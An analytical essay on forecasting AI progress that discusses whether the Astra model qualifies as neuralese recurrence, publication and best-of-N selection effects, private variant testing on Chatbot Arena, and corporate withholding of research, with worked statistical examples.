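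### Does Astra count?

Astra reached its first customers on 3 September 2026. If it counts as a model that uses neuralese recurrence, it arrived before the date by which Metaculus forecasters, in August 2025, gave such a model a 25% chance of appearing. If it doesn't count, the sceptics have been right so far. Whether it counts depends on how much reasoning a model must do between one piece of readable text and the next to qualify.

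*13 Arguments* suggests measuring this by counting serial operations, the calculations that have to happen one after another, at about five per layer. An ordinary model with 94 layers therefore performs about 470 for each token. The post counts a model as neuralese only if it performs more than 10,000 without producing readable text. The researcher Fabien Roger, whose definition the post adapts, set the threshold at 100,000.

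OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, but Astral Codex Ten uses 120 layers as an illustration. Twice that depth is 240 layers, or 1,200 serial operations, about an eighth of the lower limit. Coconut would also fall below that limit, even if Hao and colleagues used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. Its six vector steps would take roughly seven passes through the model, or about 1,700 operations.

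| Requirement | Coconut | Astra, as far as outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Sends vectors from later layers back to earlier ones | Yes | Very probably |
| Performs over 10,000 serial operations without readable text | No | Almost certainly not |
| Is a leading model that reasons in neuralese instead of human language | No | No, since it still writes out much of its reasoning |

The last requirement comes from another prediction market, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, which runs to the end of 2030. Its creator wanted a model "used by millions of people, not just a research project".

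By these standards, the AI 2027 team was right that a leading company would soon send vectors back through its model, and may have been right about the date. But the scenario needed models that could carry out long, dangerous plans without writing them down, and there is no public evidence that any company has built one. The objection that companies would already have adopted the method if it worked was reasonable for the full version, but it would have misled anyone who used it to rule out a limited one.

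A forecaster who estimated only the chance that a frontier company would adopt Coconut itself would not have anticipated Astra, because the adopted technique addressed the same bottleneck in a different way. The better question in April 2025 was whether any method of this kind would reach a frontier model. Coconut deserved some weight in that forecast, but as one of several attempts on the same problem.

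The AI 2027 team's date is four months away, so people can still agree on a test before they know whose forecast is right. A good measure would be the number of serial operations between readable tokens, because a company could publish it without revealing the rest of its design. Pachocki came close to giving this number when he compared Astra with GPT-4, and he has promised more detail about the architecture. Outsiders can't calculate it from his comparison until OpenAI gives the depth of at least one of the two models.

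## Which results get published and which are withheld

Outsiders learned about Astra's recurrent depth from an anonymous source in a news report. A forecaster who followed only research papers would have missed it, and would have read about many methods that work less well than their authors believe. Both problems are selection effects, distortions caused by people choosing which results to make public. Methods look better on paper than they are because researchers rarely publish failed experiments. Companies also withhold valuable methods, so their systems are stronger than one would expect from the published research.

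### Failed experiments

Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, and 10 of them work. Their tests detect 80% of the ideas that work and wrongly pass 5% of those that don't, so on average they get 8 real successes and 4.5 false ones. If they publish only the successes, 64% of the published results are real and 36% are false, even though nobody has cheated.

The share drops further if useless ideas get more than one try. In machine learning, trying again can be as easy as starting from different random numbers, changing a setting or switching to another benchmark. A useless idea that gets three independent tries has a $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14.3%, chance of passing at least once. The 90 useless ideas then produce 12.8 false successes, and only 38% of the published successes are real. (If the researchers also give good ideas three tries, the share is 44%.)

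More generally, if a fraction $\pi$ of ideas work, the test detects a fraction $p$ of those, and each useless idea gets $k$ tries with a chance $\alpha$ of passing each time, then

$$\text{share of published successes that are real} = \frac{\pi p}{\pi p + (1-\pi)\left[1-(1-\alpha)^k\right]}$$

| Tries for each useless idea | If 10% of ideas work | If 30% of ideas work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 87% |
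| 3 | 38% | 71% |
| 10 | 18% | 46% |

John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, made a similar calculation famous in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). The inputs here are made up, and nobody knows how many tries a typical AI preprint took, because researchers usually leave abandoned runs out of the paper.

Correcting for selective reporting hardly changes a forecast based on an ordinary preprint. The running example assumed an 80% chance that the result was real, which gave a forecast of 21.2%. Lowering that chance to 64% gives 21.0%, and lowering it to 38% gives 20.6%. The correction matters more for the rare paper that seems to remove a basic obstacle. One such paper in an earlier example raised the forecast from 3.9% to 24.2%. If it had reported only the successful one of three tries, the forecast should have risen to about 18%.

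### The best of twenty

Picking the best result also makes a gain look larger than it is. Suppose a team trains 20 variants of a model that are all equally good, and random variation gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. The team reports the highest score. For $N$ variants with normally distributed scores, the reported score exceeds the true one by an average of

$$\sigma\, m_N, \qquad m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N\, \phi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

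where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. For 20 variants $m_N$ is about 1.87, so the best one looks 3.7 points better than it is.

| Variants tried | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants. A forecaster who assumes the team tried 20 variants when it tried 100 underestimates the inflation by only 1.3 points, but one who assumes a single variant when there were 20 underestimates it by 3.7 points.

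Usually the variants do differ somewhat, so the winner is partly better and partly lucky. The real fraction of its lead over the average variant is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

If true quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 results will score about 5.3 points above the average, and half of that lead should disappear in a retest.

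### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a well-documented case of companies testing many variants. Users of the website send a prompt to two anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests.

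Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated the private testing of models before they appeared on the public leaderboard. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 contests in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, along with ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images, and none from academic laboratories. A model's answer about its origin can be wrong, and some of the site's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT, but dozens of Meta's variants gave answers that named Meta or its Llama models.

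The site published scores only for models that became public. A company could therefore test many variants, release the one users liked best, and leave no public record of the others. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

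LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains several places on the leaderboard without improving its model.

The two sides disagree much more about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points above the average variant. Elsewhere the paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants, which is hard to reconcile with this. LMArena objected that the simulated spread between variants was arbitrary. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes come in.

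Most of this disagreement disappears once luck is separated from real differences. According to the paper's appendix, 3,000 votes leave a random error with a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The appendix estimates that the best of 50 identical variants would gain 17.7 points, but its approximation, $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, is too high for numbers this small. The exact $m_N$ gives about 14, not far from LMArena's 11. For 20 variants to produce a 50-point gain, they must really differ, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. In that case, only about 3 of the 50 points come from luck, and the other 47 come from finding a variant that the site's users prefer.

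LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that a company with many tries can outrank a company that has better models on average but only one try. The score may fairly measure how much the site's users like that variant and still lead forecasters to overestimate progress in other abilities, because the company picked the variant for its popularity. Singh and colleagues also point out that the ranked version was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

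Private tests also give companies examples of what users ask. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. The version trained with none won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, while the version that got 70% of its training data from the site won 49.9%. The second version scored slightly lower on MMLU, the general multiple-choice exam, with 65.9% against 66.5%. LMArena objected that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

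Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January and that its policy had been public since March 2024. The version Willison (2024) quoted that April does allow developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test several variants, so readers of the old policy may not have realised how many variants a developer could test to get one score.

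Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena instead offered to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel. Fresh votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but they don't show how many variants the company rejected.

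### What companies keep to themselves

Publication bias would exist even if every researcher wanted to share everything that worked, and many company researchers may not. Google changed its policy in 2023 so that researchers would publish AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that leading AI companies were asking staff to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

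The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had since tightened its publication rules. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) repeats the report's account of a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and of researchers who often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers for general use now. Some papers are never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. All these articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

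Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back work showing that Google's own models performed worse, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind could therefore be withholding a paper because its method is too valuable to share or because its results are embarrassing.

Six months is a long delay in AI research. Muon went from a blog post to use in a trillion-parameter model in seven months. If Google still follows its 2023 policy, it has had the chance to use any method before publishing it, so the benchmark trend may already include the effect of a useful method from a new Google paper.

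Transparency scores also indicate that AI developers are disclosing less, though not as clearly as the headlines suggest. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 kinds of information they could disclose, such as the data they train on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that the largest falls were Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18.

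But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its scoring, made several criteria stricter, and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Stricter criteria probably explain some of the rest. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the changes to the index explain this less easily. Google and OpenAI got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

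The index covers much more than research methods. DeepSeek scored only 32 in December 2025, the month it published a detailed paper on mHC. Because the company publishes its designs, outsiders could see that DeepSeek-V4 used the method. They can rarely trace methods this way at Google or OpenAI, so what they know about how methods reach large models comes disproportionately from the more open developers.

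In a July 2026 preprint, Ioannidis and two colleagues examined 317 AI companies worth over a billion dollars and found that 166 had never led a research paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. In 2025 the whole group led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers. These figures don't show a decline in publishing, and many of the companies may sell products built on other people's models and have little research to publish. The study covers only private companies, which leaves out Google and Meta.

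Companies have ordinary business reasons for not publishing research. Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, contrasts AI with the drug industry, where a company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but the rest of the industry used the design for free. Peer review can also take months, so companies increasingly announce work in blog posts and technical reports, and some of the missing papers exist in those forms.

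The same pressures affect outside evaluators. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it removes confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major cuts. A forecaster should check for that disclosure, because an evaluator's report can have gaps for the same reasons as a company's own.

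### Is silence bad news?

One argument from economics would make this secrecy informative. In 1981, Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each concluded that buyers should assume the worst about a product's quality when the seller could prove it but doesn't.

Suppose four companies test their models and score 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. Each wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible, and can withhold the score but not lie about it. If all of them stay silent, outsiders will assume the average, 50, for each. The companies with 60 and 80 do better by revealing their scores. Outsiders then know that a silent company has 20 or 40 and assume 30, so the company with 40 reveals its score too. That leaves only the company with 20 silent, so outsiders can work out its score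 as well.

This fails when the best results are also the most valuable to hide. Suppose the company that scored 80 would have to reveal how it did so and would lose its lead over competitors, so it stays silent whatever outsiders assume. The company that scored 60 still reveals its score. The silent companies then have scores of 20, 40 and 80, an average of about 47, so the company that scored 40 prefers to stay silent too. Silence is then almost no evidence of a low score, since 47 is close to the average of 50 for all four companies, and one of the silent companies has the best model.

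Safety concerns can also lead companies to withhold results. In 2023 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever called the company's earlier openness "wrong", because AI would become too powerful to share freely. A company that believes this has more reason to withhold results as its systems become more capable. A company may also use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy. In either case, outsiders can't assume that it is hiding a failure.

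The argument also requires outsiders to know that a company has a result to reveal, and to penalise the company for staying silent. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company tried a method and failed, tried it and succeeded, or never tried it. Investors don't seem to penalise silence, since Ioannidis and his colleagues found a correlation of only 0.017 between a company's value and its number of papers. Investors may have private information that is more useful to them than papers, or they may not be checking what companies publish.

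Silence sometimes hides failure. Theranos, a blood-testing company, claimed that its machine could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood. In February 2015, Ioannidis criticised its "stealth research" because no outside scientists had reviewed the claims (Salon, 2022). The company collapsed not long afterwards. Because Theranos had said that its product worked, an honest company in its position would have had good reason to show the evidence. A company that says nothing about a training method has made no claim that needs support.

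Forecasters can therefore infer more from a missing benchmark score than from a missing paper. Reporting a score takes little effort and reveals almost nothing about how a model works. If a developer leaves a standard test out of its launch table after including it last time, the most likely explanation is a disappointing result. Developers may also withhold high scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, although they did publish the high Cybench scores that many forecasters expected them to hide in 2025.

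### Correcting for attempts nobody reported

The number of attempts behind a surprising result is the most useful thing to know about it. Suppose a preprint reports a gain of at least 4 points, random variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the method's true gain is either 4 points or zero. With one try, a method that works has a 50% chance of producing such a result, and a useless one has a 2.3% chance. With 20 tries, a method that works is almost certain to produce one at least once, but the chance for a useless method rises to 37%.

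| Number of tries | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the method works, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 71% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 23% |
| Unknown (equally likely to be 1 or 20) | 3.8 | 30% |

The last row describes the usual situation, and its ratio is much closer to the ratio for 20 tries than to the ratio for one. A useless method would need luck to pass on a single try, so a reported success is some evidence that there were many tries. Forecasters who don't know the number of tries should therefore discount a result nearly as much as if they knew there had been many.

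Researchers can remove this doubt by registering an experiment, which means publishing what they will compare and what will count as success before they run it. Registration helps only if readers also see the failures, since a company could register twenty experiments and publicize one success. It is also less useful for exploratory work, where researchers don't yet know what to compare.

A fixed set of tasks chosen by someone other than the developer, such as the ten First Proof problems, can also limit selective reporting. A developer that chooses its own tasks can at least disclose how many it tried, as OpenAI did for its October mathematics release.

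A forecaster doesn't always need to know how many attempts were made. If researchers chose their best variant on one test and then ran it again on a new one, luck on the first test can't inflate the second score, however many variants they tried. The second result deserves more weight than a larger gain on the first test. If there was no second test, a paper that reports several runs and their spread at least shows how much luck could have contributed. The Tencent retest reported both and also corrected for the number of methods it compared.

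Forecasters have to correct for secrecy differently, because adjusting published results can't reveal methods that companies never published. They can start from the performance of the best released systems, since a secret method that improves a released model will raise its scores. Methods used only in unreleased systems won't affect those scores, so the forecast should also allow for the gap between internal and public models. A lack of papers on a topic is weak evidence that companies have made no progress on it.

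The two selection effects could cancel out in the total number of working methods, but only by luck. In the first example, researchers published 8 real successes and 4.5 false ones. If companies also kept 4.5 working methods secret, both the number of published successes and the number of working methods would be 12.5. A forecaster who relied on the published results would get the total right, but in predicting what the next model could do would count on several useless methods and miss the secret ones, which may well be the most valuable, since companies had the most reason to hide those.
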